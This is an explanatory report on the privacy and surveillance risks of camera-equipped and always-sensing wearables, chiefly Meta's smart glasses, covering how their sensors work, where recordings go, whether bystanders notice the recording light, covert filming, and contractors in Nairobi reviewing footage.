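# Privacy and surveillance risks of camera-equipped and always-sensing wearable devices

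## What do these devices sense, and whose data do they take?

Wearable devices are small computers that people wear for much of the day, such as glasses, watches, rings, fitness bands, and pendants or pins that record speech. Their cameras and microphones pick up the surroundings, including other people, while other sensors measure the wearer's pulse and movements. The privacy risks therefore fall on both the wearer and bystanders. A bystander is anyone else the device senses, such as a friend across the table, a stranger on the train or a child in the background of a holiday video.

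Wearers have more control over their data than bystanders do. The wearer usually chose the device (though sometimes an employer or a parent did), has an account with the maker and can change the settings. A bystander can do none of this and often does not know that the device is capturing their data. That lack of knowledge also weakens bystanders' legal rights. *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of the G7 privacy authorities' positions by France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, points out that people who do not know that a device captured their data will not ask to see or erase it.

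### The devices

CNIL sorts smart glasses into four types. Basic models handle calls and music, mostly without AI. Standard models add a voice assistant and often a camera, and are the most common kind in shops. Augmented-reality models look much the same but have a built-in screen for messages or video. Mixed-reality models place three-dimensional virtual objects in the wearer's view, where they interact with the physical room. Most of the privacy argument concerns glasses with a camera and microphones, which is usually what "smart glasses" means when the term is used on its own.

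The best-known standard models are the Ray-Ban and Oakley frames that Meta makes with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica. In June 2026 the two companies added a cheaper line under Meta's own name, at $299 according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Essilorluxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta pitched glasses as the ideal device for "an all-day AI assistant", and the new line came in 26 styles and takes prescription lenses. This matters for privacy because people who need glasses to see keep them on in changing rooms and clinics. Meta also sells a model with a screen in one lens. Its rivals include Xiaomi, RayNeo, Rokid and XREAL. Google's Android XR glasses had not yet appeared in late September 2026, according to Schoon's *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* (2026).

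Watches, rings and bands mostly sense the wearer. A typical smartwatch has a pulse sensor, motion sensors, a GPS receiver and a microphone. A ring has room for pulse, motion and temperature sensors and relies on the phone for the rest. Few of these devices have a camera.

Most recording pendants and pins, which hang from the neck or clip to a collar, have microphones but no camera. Their software turns a day's conversations into transcripts and summaries. Plaud's NotePin starts recording when the wearer presses it, whereas the Friend pendant listens whenever it is on. Humane's AI Pin had a camera, but the company stopped selling it in February 2025.

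These families increasingly overlap. CNIL lists heart rate, breathing and sleep among the things smart glasses can track, and some models try to estimate stress or mood. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 head-worn platforms and finds a camera, microphones and motion sensors on almost all of them. One research model, Aria Gen 2, also reads the wearer's pulse. Another, OCOSense, uses light to measure facial movements.

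### The sensors

A camera focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, each of which measures the brightness of a small patch of the scene. The Ray-Ban Meta's sensor has about 12 million of these cells. When recording video, the camera repeats the measurement about 30 times a second. The photo or video captures everything in view, including faces, name badges, a laptop screen or letters on a kitchen table, whether or not the wearer was looking at them. The file usually also records the time, and sometimes the location.

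A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which a chip measures at least 16,000 times a second for speech and up to 48,000 times to capture a wider range of frequencies. Smart glasses tend to have several microphones. Sound reaches each one at a slightly different time, and software can use those differences to work out where a voice comes from and separate the wearer's speech from everyone else's.

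A GPS receiver only receives signals and does not transmit them. Satellites broadcast the time and their own positions, and the receiver compares how long signals from at least four of them took to arrive. From that it calculates the exact time and its latitude, longitude and height, with the position accurate to within a few metres under open sky. It typically does this once a second during a run or a walk, producing a list of timestamped points. Many rings and glasses have no receiver and use the phone's position instead.

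Photoplethysmography, or PPG, measures the pulse with light. A small lamp, often green, shines into the skin, and a detector next to it measures how much light comes back. Blood absorbs green light well, so when a heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels, slightly less light returns, and then the level recovers. The raw signal is a large, steady value from skin and tissue with a small ripple on top, which the device samples perhaps 25 to 100 times a second. Software usually flips the ripple so that each beat appears as a peak, with a steep rise, a slower fall and often a second, smaller bump. If the peaks are 0.8 seconds apart, the heart rate is 60 divided by 0.8, or 75 beats a minute. The shape of the wave and the small variations between beats also carry information about the heart and blood vessels that the heart rate alone does not include.

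An accelerometer contains a microscopic weight on springs. When the device speeds up, slows down or tilts, the weight shifts, which changes an electrical property of the sensor. The chip uses this change to measure acceleration in three directions, commonly 25 to 100 times a second. A device lying still on a table shows a constant 1 g because the springs hold the weight up against gravity, and how that 1 g is divided among the three directions reveals the device's tilt. Walking produces a regular pattern of about two peaks a second. Most devices pair the accelerometer with a gyroscope, which measures rotation.

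These streams differ greatly in size. An accelerometer that records three two-byte numbers 50 times a second produces about 26 megabytes a day, which is usually less than one minute of high-definition video. Motion and pulse data are therefore easy to collect around the clock and keep for years, which is not yet true of video.

Battery life also limits how long smart glasses can film. Gao and colleagues list a typical battery life of nine hours for the Ray-Ban Meta, which has no display, and 45 minutes for Snap's Spectacles, which have to draw graphics over the wearer's view. A battery that fits in a spectacle frame cannot run a camera all day, so smart glasses mostly film when the wearer presses a button or speaks, while a watch or ring senses continuously without anyone deciding when to capture data. A device that responds to a spoken wake phrase has to listen all the time, normally by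 checking a few seconds of sound on its own chip and then overwriting them. It records only on command, unless another sound triggers it by mistake.

### From the sensor to the server

When a watch takes a pulse reading at three in the morning, its detector measures the returning light and the watch holds a few seconds of the waveform in memory. Its chip finds the peaks, calculates a rate of, say, 58 beats a minute and stores that number as the first lasting copy. When the watch next connects to the phone, it sends the number over Bluetooth to an app, which keeps a second copy. The app then uploads the number to the maker's server, which stores a third copy, and the company may also make backups. A model on the server combines the night's readings with motion data to produce a sleep score, a new piece of personal data that no sensor measured. If the wearer has linked another health or fitness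 app, that app may receive copies as well.

Some devices discard the waveform within seconds, and others upload it so that the maker can improve its algorithms. The European authorities that CNIL cites hold that companies should delete raw data once they have extracted what they need. The authorities also observe that wearers can often see the interpreted result in an app but can rarely access the raw readings, so they have little means of checking the result.

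A video clip takes a similar route but can end up in more places. When the wearer presses a button, the capture light, a small lamp meant to alert bystanders, comes on and the glasses record and store the clip. The file then moves to the phone, generally over Wi-Fi because video files are too large for low-power Bluetooth. If the phone backs up its photos, a cloud service also gets a copy. If the wearer posts the clip, the social network has it too, as does anyone who saves it from there. Outside developers can also access the Ray-Ban Meta's sensor streams through the paired phone, as Gao and colleagues describe, so their apps could also hold a copy.

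Data can also leave the glasses when the wearer asks the assistant a question, such as what a menu says. The chip in the frame can run compact image and sound models, but Gao and colleagues note that the larger assistants, which handle pictures and language together, rely on the phone or a cloud service. The picture and the spoken question may therefore travel to a company's computers, where a model produces the answer. Depending on the terms and settings, the company may keep both, use them to train later models, or show them to human reviewers. The picture may include the diner at the next table, and deleting it from the glasses does not delete copies stored elsewhere.

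A clip preserves what happened in front of the sensor, whereas a sleep score is an inference that software draws from recordings or readings, and it can be wrong. CNIL's compendium warns that raw motion data can support inferences about mood, physical health and driving habits, and that users may not realise this. A company that keeps old readings can also run a better model over them years later and learn something that nobody could have extracted when they were collected. This makes it hard for wearers to consent sensibly, because they agree to the collection of a signal without knowing what it will eventually reveal.

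### From Google Glass to ordinary frames

The Canadian engineer Steve Mann began building head-worn computers and cameras around 1980, and in the 1990s he streamed what he saw to the web. His early equipment was bulky and easy to notice. Google brought the idea to a wider public in April 2013, when it began delivering Google Glass to selected buyers for $1,500. Glass had a small prism above one eye and a 5-megapixel camera. Casinos and cinema owners banned it, people nicknamed its wearers "Glassholes", and in February 2014 a woman said that patrons in a San Francisco bar had attacked her for wearing it. Google ended consumer sales in January 2015 but sold a workplace version until March 2023.

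In September 2021, Facebook and EssilorLuxottica released Ray-Ban Stories, which put cameras into familiar sunglasses. The improved Ray-Ban Meta followed in October 2023. CNIL now says manufacturers are focusing on designs that are "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses". People could object to Google Glass because they could see it from across a room, and the newer designs remove that crude protection.

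EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. The company had sold 2 million between October 2023 and February 2025, so UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) estimates a total of around 9 million by early 2026. Omdia counted 8.7 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in 2025, 7.4 million of them Meta's, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026).

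Estimates of AI glasses shipments for 2026 conflict. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026) reports that Omdia counted 4.2 million in the first half of the year. Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) gives the growth over a year earlier as 127% and Meta's share as 81.3%. Another firm, Counterpoint, puts growth over the same period at 263%, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). The two firms also disagree on whether shipments have risen or fallen since the second half of 2025. Omdia's figures together imply a fall from about 6.8 million to 4.2 million, whereas Counterpoint reports a 22% rise for glasses without displays, which make up 96% of its total. Different definitions of the category may explain part of this, or Omdia may have revised its count for 2025.

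Forecasts deserve similar caution. In June, IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) predicted 13.6 million shipments of display-less glasses in 2026 and an average price falling from about $376 to $229 by 2030. Given Omdia's half-year count, reaching that shipment total would require more than 9 million in the second half. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter. By October the company was reporting only 20% growth in wearables, although EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) notes that this category also includes its hearing glasses. Growth may well be slowing, but millions of camera-equipped frames are already in use.

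Horne writes that Counterpoint lists public concern about cameras among the things that could hold back the market and expects more makers to leave the camera out. Meta is already adding an audio-only model, Engage reports, though those glasses will still have microphones.

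## Can bystanders tell when they are being recorded?

Someone filming with a phone normally has to take it out, hold it up and point it. People nearby can see this and know what it means, so they can turn away, step out of view or object. Someone wearing camera glasses only has to tap the frame or speak a command, and the camera films whatever the wearer is facing, which in a conversation is the other person's face. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that people could negotiate over ordinary photography because they could see it happening, and that glasses remove that cue.

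Smart glasses with ordinary-looking frames hide the camera and look much the same whether or not they are recording. On Meta's glasses, only the capture light shows that the camera is recording. The light protects bystanders if they see it, know what it means and still have time to react.

### How visible is the light?

Meta's capture light is a white LED on the front of the frame. The light on the 2021 Ray-Ban Stories was very small, and Meta enlarged it for the next model after criticism from Ireland's data-protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU (Nicolaus, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, 2026). Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives the diameter as 0.9 mm for the old light and 2 mm for the new one, which has about five times the area. Meta also made the light blink. According to ConnectSafely's *Guide to Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, the company has claimed that people can see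 it from 25 feet (about 7.6 metres).

From five metres away, a 2 mm indicator lamp spans about 1.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), close to the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. The eye can detect a smaller bright point, such as a star, but only if it stands out from its background. In full sun, the frame and face around the lamp can easily reflect a hundred times as much light as they do in an office, so a lamp that is obvious indoors may be invisible outside. An LED set into a frame also tends to send most of its light forwards, so less of it reaches someone standing to the side.

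Two German authorities have tested the recording light and reached opposite conclusions. The Federal Network Agency, which enforces a German ban on recording devices disguised as everyday objects, examined several Ray-Ban Meta models from various distances and in various lighting. It judged that a bystander up to five metres away could clearly tell that the wearer was recording. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner examined the first and second generations and found the light hard to see in many settings, especially outdoors and in sunshine. Nicolaus's *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (2026) reports the commissioner's view that only people who are close by and looking at the glasses almost head-on will regularly notice the light.

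Neither authority has published enough detail for its test to be repeated. The Federal Network Agency refused to show Nicolaus its records and does not currently plan to publish them, while the Hamburg report omits the distances and angles. Both sets of testers also knew that there was a light and where to look for it, unlike a stranger on a train. The five-metre figure is therefore best read as the distance at which an attentive observer can see the light in reasonable conditions. Hamburg's finding about sunlight is easier to believe because it fits the optics and the experience of wearers described below.

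The light's behaviour varies with the model and the task. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes a bright flash of about one second for a still photo. During video, the light alternates between dim and bright on first-generation glasses, and between off and bright on second-generation glasses. The investigators found the second-generation light somewhat easier to see. The photo flash comes as the wearer takes the picture, so a bystander who notices it has no time to turn away.

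### Do people know what it means?

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, has surveyed adults about smart glasses. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that 61% did not correctly recognise the LED as a recording signal and that 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. If the first figure is right, at most 39% of bystanders would understand that the wearer was recording, even if they all saw the light.

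Soares gives no sample size, question wording or method. The results could depend heavily on whether people had to name the indicator light's purpose from a close-up photo or saw it blink on someone's face. HateAid also has a stake in the result. It has filed a criminal complaint against Meta and several retailers over the glasses, and its *Big Brother is watching* calls for a German sales ban on one model. The percentages shouldn't be treated as precise, though other evidence supports the same conclusion.

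In the United States, only 20% of adults in a Security.org survey were very confident that they could recognise camera glasses, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026). The survey measured confidence rather than skill, so some of that 20% may be wrong. Bystanders can also notice a recording light without knowing what it means. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (Bipat et al., 2019) reports interviews with people who wore Spectacles, the camera glasses made by the company behind Snapchat. One wearer said that in most of the clips people were asking what the light was, so the camera was already running by the time the wearer explained it.

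None of this work measures how often an unprepared bystander notices a recording. To measure this, researchers would have to put wearers among people who did not know the study's purpose, record only some of the time, and count both missed recordings and false alarms. *Seeing the Recording*, a TU Wien study that was recruiting in 2026, partly addresses this by showing participants short videos of social situations with different recording indicators. But watching a screen for 15 minutes directs more attention to the glasses than a real conversation would.

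### When the light stays off

On newer models, the camera can be in use while the light is off. The light comes on only for what Meta calls "active capture", when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, and not for AI features such as translating a menu or finding a set of keys. On the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta, the light is designed to come on whenever the camera is in use, but the Hamburg investigators found that it glows only weakly during AI use.

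Meta argues that people stop noticing a signal they see constantly, so a light that blinked through every question to the assistant would teach bystanders to ignore it, even when someone was filming them. Meta also says that bystanders mainly care about pictures a wearer might share, and that it takes steps such as removing key identifying information from images when the light is off. The worry about habituation is reasonable, but a bystander who has learned to look for the light will wrongly conclude that the camera is not in use when the assistant is using it, and has no way to check what Meta removes.

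Accidental recordings seem to be a smaller problem. PPC Land reports that the wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer spoke it in the Hamburg tests. False activations were rare, came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and usually stopped once the system detected the mistake.

Deliberate concealment is more serious. Meta's tamper detection should stop the camera from recording when something covers the light, but the Hamburg investigators defeated it. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* has since reported that testing confirmed a fix in new firmware. *Die Zukunft des Sehens?* (Schmidt, 2026) cites media reports that people with some technical skill can also disable the light permanently. The firmware fix may not help with glasses that someone has already altered.

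### What wearers make of it

Wearers of the glasses also considered the light ineffective in *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024), a 14-day diary study of Ray-Ban Stories with final interviews. The researchers recruited the 15 wearers, six existing users and nine new ones, through a Reddit forum for the product. Gao and colleagues list the reasons for the wearers' doubts as glare, distance, crowds and bystanders' unfamiliarity with the signal, and note that the study did not measure how often bystanders detected the light.

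Fifteen people from one forum cannot represent all wearers. They were also using the older 0.9 mm lamp, so the findings about glare and distance may be somewhat too harsh for current models. But members of a fan forum have little reason to criticize the product unfairly.

The diaries also show that wearers wanted a signal conspicuous enough to tell bystanders about a recording but discreet enough not to draw attention to the wearer, a conflict that a bigger lamp would not resolve. Many felt responsible for protecting other people's privacy, which *In Focus, Out of Privacy* describes as an emotional burden, and they also sensed a stigma. New wearers thought more critically about the glasses than existing users did, which suggests that the people who film most may be the least concerned.

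### How the setting changes expectations

Wang and colleagues surveyed wearers and bystanders in mainland China to compare their views. They recruited 232 wearers from enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums, and 293 bystanders from university mailing lists. The wearer group included potential users, and only 23.3% of the group had ever used camera glasses. All participants first saw product photographs that showed the indicator light and read an explanation of what it signals. They then rated six scenes on seven-point scales, in which 4 is neutral. Bystanders rated their own privacy concern, and wearers rated their concern about affecting others.

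Wearers found recording reasonable on average in every scene, from 5.92 on a street with travel companions down to 4.17 in a gym among strangers. Bystanders were more concerned overall, at 5.07 against the wearers' 4.59, and most concerned in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26). The gap between the groups varied by scene:

| Scene | Other people present | Bystanders' concern minus wearers' |
|---|---|---|
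| Private party | Friends | 0.79 |
| Shopping mall | Strangers | 0.72 |
| Street | Travel companions | 0.51 |
| Gym | Strangers | 0.42 |
| Hospital | Strangers | No significant difference |
| Meeting room | Colleagues | No significant difference |

Wearers in the hospital scene broadly shared the bystanders' unease, but they were less willing to act on it than bystanders expected. Wang and colleagues compared what bystanders expected with what wearers would offer and found the largest gaps in the gym scene: 1.04 points on sharing footage, 0.98 on explaining what the recording contains, 0.81 on asking for consent first and 0.71 on giving notice unprompted. The hospital showed a similar pattern, and the gaps were smaller in scenes with familiar people. Across all six scenes together, the groups differed reliably only on sharing and prior consent.

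The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which Wang and colleagues based their scenes, explains the gym result. Secrecy alone would not explain it, because everyone in the room can already see everyone else. Nissenbaum's theory holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. These norms govern what people may appropriately reveal there and how far the information may travel. Applying them requires considering the setting, the roles of the people involved and the terms on which information passes between them, such as a patient's understanding that a doctor will keep a confidence.

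People in a gym accept that others will glance at them while they exercise, on the understanding that what others see won't be recorded or shared outside the gym. A video records the same scene, and posting it shows it to people who have no role in the gym. The information is the same but reaches a different audience, which would explain why the widest gap concerned sharing. Wang and colleagues add that society has not yet agreed on norms for camera glasses, so a wearer and a bystander can each believe that they are following the rules.

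The theory is better at explaining why settings matter than at predicting how much, and it accounts less well for the party. Bystanders' extra concern was greatest there, among friends, even though demands for information and protection diverged less in familiar company. Perhaps wearers treat friendship as permission, while their friends assume that whatever happens at a party will remain private. That is plausible, but the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

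Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. Avoiding the camera was the most common choice, at 52% to 80%, while 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In the meeting room, 35% would accept the recording, compared with 10% to 15% in the other scenes, and Wang and colleagues suspect that workplace hierarchy discourages objections. These answers are predictions about an imagined scene in which the bystander already knows about the camera, whereas in practice bystanders would have to notice it before they could respond.

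Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the light was sufficient, even after the researchers had explained it to them. They complained that it is too small, that it cannot be seen in bright surroundings, that people unfamiliar with it do not know what it means, and that a wearer can block it. Bystanders were concerned regardless of how familiar they were with the glasses, while more experienced wearers were less concerned. This matches the diary study, although the survey cannot show whether using the glasses reduces concern or whether less concerned people are more likely to buy them.

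More than 80% of the participants had a university degree, and norms in China may differ from those elsewhere, but European surveys find similar unease. In Austria, 69% of people aged 16 and over feel unsettled when someone nearby wears smart glasses, and 41% feel very unsettled, according to APA-OTS's *Umfrage zeigt* (2026). The campaign group that commissioned the poll wants a ban, which may have influenced its choice of question. The German industry association Bitkom has no such motive. Schmidt reports that 76% of respondents in its survey did not want anyone to record them with such glasses. In the same survey, 43% were interested in wearing a pair, so a good number of them must also object to being recorded.

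The Austrian question was about people who wear smart glasses, whether or not they are recording. When bystanders cannot tell whether someone is recording, they suspect every wearer, including a blind person who uses the camera to read signs.

### What covert filming looks like

Some wearers post footage of people who did not know they were being recorded. University of Sydney researchers analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 linked to pick-up artists, men who approach women to get a phone number or social media handle and post the encounter for an audience. The videos included women filmed at work, in the gym and in swimwear at the beach. In a subset of covert videos shot from the wearer's point of view, the researchers classed about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment (University of Sydney, *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests*, 2026).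 Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away. About 43% of the videos analysed drew abusive comments about the woman, and some commenters revealed her personal details.

These percentages apply to pick-up videos and cannot be generalised to all smart-glasses wearers. The researchers searched specifically for such videos, and the men had chosen which encounters to post, probably favouring those that would attract viewers. The university calls the findings early and does not give the size of the covert subset. The researchers judged "potential harassment" from the footage, without the women's own accounts. The sample does show that these videos have an audience and that the harm can continue long after the conversation ends. The researchers expect that platform moderation will often miss these videos because they can pass for ordinary social encounters.

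Nicolaus cites reporting by the broadcaster SWR on two women in Germany whom wearers allegedly filmed in secret, one by Hamburg's Alster lake and one at the Munich Oktoberfest. Doughty Street Chambers' *Through the looking glass* describes a man in Britain who reportedly pleaded guilty to voyeurism after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent. Reported cases undercount the problem because a woman who never learns she was recorded cannot report it.

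Recording also happens between people who know each other. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *The connected gaze*, a report it had commissioned from a digital sociologist. The sociologist interviewed users and non-users of smart glasses and found that people sometimes use the glasses for "interpersonal surveillance", in which individuals watch one another, and to gather evidence. People also differ widely in how well they can use the devices, which creates an imbalance of power between the person recording and the person on camera. Interviews can show that such uses exist, but not how common they are. The report does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's position.

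The need to gather evidence complicates the case for conspicuous notice. Someone who records a threatening neighbour may have good reason to hide it, and a working indicator light would expose them. But covert recording would also let a controlling person build a file on their partner, and the light would reveal the recording in both cases.

### Do phones and hidden cameras make the point moot?

Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* reports that Meta answered its critics by saying the glasses have a light and technology to stop people covering it, and that photos and videos stay on the device unless the wearer shares them with Meta. This last measure limits what Meta receives, but it does little for the women in the Sydney videos because the wearer shared the footage.

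A broader defence of smart glasses is that people could already film covertly without them. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that phones have long made this possible, but that glasses make it easier. In Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*, the writer describes taking thousands of photographs in public places, many with a conspicuous digital camera, and finding that people do not notice. The article adds that glasses with a camera are available on Amazon for about $50.

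This argument is persuasive for street scenes. A passer-by in the background of a holiday clip would probably not have noticed a phone either, and a brighter recording light would change little. Better lights on Meta's glasses also wouldn't stop a determined voyeur, who can buy a camera with no light.

The defence is weaker at conversational distance. To film someone's face with a phone from a metre away, a person has to hold it up where the subject and others nearby can see it. A phone hidden in a pocket or held low gives a poor view. Glasses record steadily from eye level and leave both hands free, as the covert pick-up videos require. Pixel Envy also accepts that people are more guarded in a locker room than on a train, and considers the worry about such places correct. In the Chinese survey, too, bystanders were most concerned in the gym and the hospital.

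People who buy cheap spy glasses usually already intend to film in secret, whereas millions of people now wear camera glasses such as Meta's for music, calls or the prescription in the lenses. Some of these wearers will film covertly on impulse because the camera is already on their face. CNIL also warns that moderately priced glasses could fill social spaces with sensors. It is unknown how much more covert filming this causes. None of these studies compares how often phone owners and glasses wearers film people in secret, and a comparison based on complaints would miss recordings that nobody noticed.

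## Where do recordings and readings go, and who sees them?

A bystander who notices the camera cannot tell where the picture will go. The wearer may not know either, because the same glasses handle video clips, questions to the assistant and livestreams differently. A clip can stay on the wearer's own devices, but a picture the glasses take to answer a question goes to the maker, whose contractors may look at it.

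### Clips, questions and livestreams

Meta's glasses store a clip until the wearer imports it to their phone. During the import, the Meta AI app holds a temporary copy, which it clears shortly afterwards, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. The clip is then stored in the phone's photo library like any other video and is no longer on the glasses. Meta (2026) says "You, and only you" can see such pictures, unless the wearer chooses to share them.

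When an optional setting called cloud media is on, photos and videos from Ray-Ban Meta glasses go automatically to Meta's servers, which keep them for 30 days, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026). Some features require this setting, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice command. Meta told Engadget that it does not use these files for advertising or AI training, and that deleting one in the app also deletes the copy on the server.

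When the wearer asks about their surroundings, such as what kind of plant is on the windowsill, the glasses take a picture and send it to the assistant. The picture never appears in the wearer's gallery, but Meta stores it, and contractors may view and label it to help train Meta's AI. In a live AI session, a running conversation about whatever is in the camera's view, the material can include video. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a 2026 guide for shop staff, states that the capture light stays on throughout such a session. On newer models, the light stays off for a single question, so bystanders get less notice.

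A livestream reaches its audience while the wearer is still filming, so nobody can review or edit the footage first, and viewers can save it. Meta also uses automated systems and human moderators to enforce its rules on anything shared to Facebook or Instagram.

Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company by default keeps recordings and transcripts of what people say to the assistant for up to a year, and trained reviewers process some of them. The recordings include background sound, so Meta can also store a friend's half of a conversation. Meta changes the pitch before reviewers listen, which disguises the voice but leaves the words unchanged. When its systems recognise that the assistant was activated by mistake, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days. Accidental recordings that the systems miss can be kept for the full year unless the wearer finds and deletes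 them in the app.

### What "always enabled" means

MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta emailed owners in April 2025 about two changes. The assistant's use of the camera would be "always enabled" unless the wearer turned off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase, and wearers could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta's glasses in May 2026. His office described "always enabled" as a mode in which the glasses process video for Meta AI with the light off, according to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*. The phrase is better read as standing permission for the assistant to take a picture whenever a question seems to need one, since the battery could not support filming all day. The wearer cannot keep the wake phrase for music and calls while denying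 the assistant the camera. Meta's glasses listen continuously only during a live AI session, according to Sunglass Hut's guide for staff, although the glasses must always check for the wake phrase.

The second change depends on where the wearer lives. Engadget reports that, as of August 2026, wearers in the EU could still refuse voice storage but those in the United States could not. Meta does not need to keep the recordings for the product to work. On the older Ray-Ban Stories, a wearer can switch storage off. Meta then deletes each recording right after processing it, and the voice controls still work.

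Since 27 May 2026, Meta has used people's interactions with Meta AI in the EU to improve its AI, according to Sunglass Hut. European data-protection law governs the legal basis for such training. The British regulator's basic position, according to CNIL, is that companies must tell users when they use recordings this way.

### What reviewers in Nairobi saw

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published an investigation into the people who label this material (TechCabal, *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*). The labellers worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company contracted by Meta. One nervous worker spoke to the reporters at a hotel in the city (Kanchwala, 2026).

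The Decoder reports that some of the work involved describing and categorising objects in images and videos so that Meta's models could learn to recognise them. Reviewers also rated the assistant's answers, comparing each reply with what the wearer asked and what the camera captured to judge whether it was accurate and useful. Meta uses the ratings to improve later replies. Reviewers need to see what was in front of the glasses to judge, for example, whether the assistant identified a plant correctly.

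The reviewers told the newspapers that they had seen people using the toilet, changing clothes, having sex and watching pornography. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that they had also seen bank cards and sensitive documents. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted one worker who doubted that the people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

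UploadVR attributes much of this to accidents. When Meta introduced visual questions in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the glasses would take a picture. An update late that year let the assistant infer from the question whether it needed one. This made the feature easier to use, but if the glasses mistook other words for the wake phrase, the ordinary talk that followed could trigger an unrequested picture.

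The Hamburg tests found such false activations rare, but that does not rule out UploadVR's explanation. If each of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 activated by mistake once a year, they would make 7 million unintended recordings a year, though only some would include a picture. Other wearers may have asked a question on purpose, or left a live session running, without thinking about what else was in view. The workers' accounts do not show how much of the footage was recorded by accident and how much through carelessness, or what share of it was intimate.

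Meta responded that it filters visual data before review, including by blurring faces and number plates. The workers said the blurring sometimes failed. Members of the European Parliament have since asked the European Commission about those failures and the transfer of Europeans' data to Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*. Software can only blur the faces it detects, and faces in head-worn footage are often turned away, badly lit or partly out of frame. Blurring faces and number plates also leaves bodies, bedrooms and bank card numbers visible.

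Sama barred reviewers from bringing recording devices to work. This makes a leak less likely, but wearers may simply object to a stranger seeing their recordings.

Meta has generally said that contractors sometimes review what people "share" with Meta AI. This is accurate only if asking a question counts as sharing. Many wearers would probably not use the word that way, and it does not fit an accidental picture, which the wearer never decided to send. Kanchwala notes that Meta said humans may review interactions but did not directly address intimate footage reaching the reviewers.

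Reports also conflict on whether the wearers had agreed. Fortune's March article attributes the footage to people who opted into sharing data for AI training, whereas UploadVR found that Meta AI offered no way to opt out of human review. The Decoder's reading of the terms may reconcile these accounts. Meta, it reported, asked for active consent before storing voice recordings for product improvement, but wearers could not turn off the assistant's processing of speech and images, which Meta could pass to third parties. On that reading, a wearer could refuse voice storage and still have a picture sent to Nairobi.

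Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying that the company did not meet its standards. Sama disputed this, and on 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. The article presents the job losses as a consequence of speaking out. The timing is consistent with that but does not prove it, and Meta gave a different reason. Ending the contract does not prevent further review of footage, since another contractor can do the same work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that wearers had sued in the United States over the review of intimate footage.

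Human review of recordings is common in the industry. According to UploadVR, Amazon, Google and Apple have all used contractors to check what people say to their assistants. Apple made the review opt-in after *The Guardian* reported in 2019 that contractors had overheard private moments through Siri, and Google lets people opt out. Meta could have learned from both examples before it sold its first glasses, whose cameras capture much more than a home speaker does.

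### The September 2026 setting

Meta added an opt-out in September 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). When the setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", is off, Meta does not store the pictures that the glasses take for the assistant, show them to human reviewers or train on them (The News International, 2026, *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?*). The assistant still answers questions, though visual reminders may work less well.

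This is a real improvement, and it deals with the problem the Nairobi reviewers described, at least for wearers who find the switch. But it applies only to new pictures, not to those Meta has already processed, and it does not cover voice interactions or metadata, including the text descriptions the AI writes of each picture. A description of someone undressing in a bathroom is much less intrusive than the photo, but it still records what happened.

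The setting matters most to blind and partially sighted wearers, to whom Meta has promoted the glasses heavily. Engadget advises wearers not to use the AI features with documents that contain personal details. A sighted wearer loses little by following that advice, but someone who cannot read a bank letter may own the glasses mainly to have them read it aloud. Such wearers share far more of their lives with the assistant than people who ask it about plants, and until September they could not use it this way without Meta keeping the pictures.

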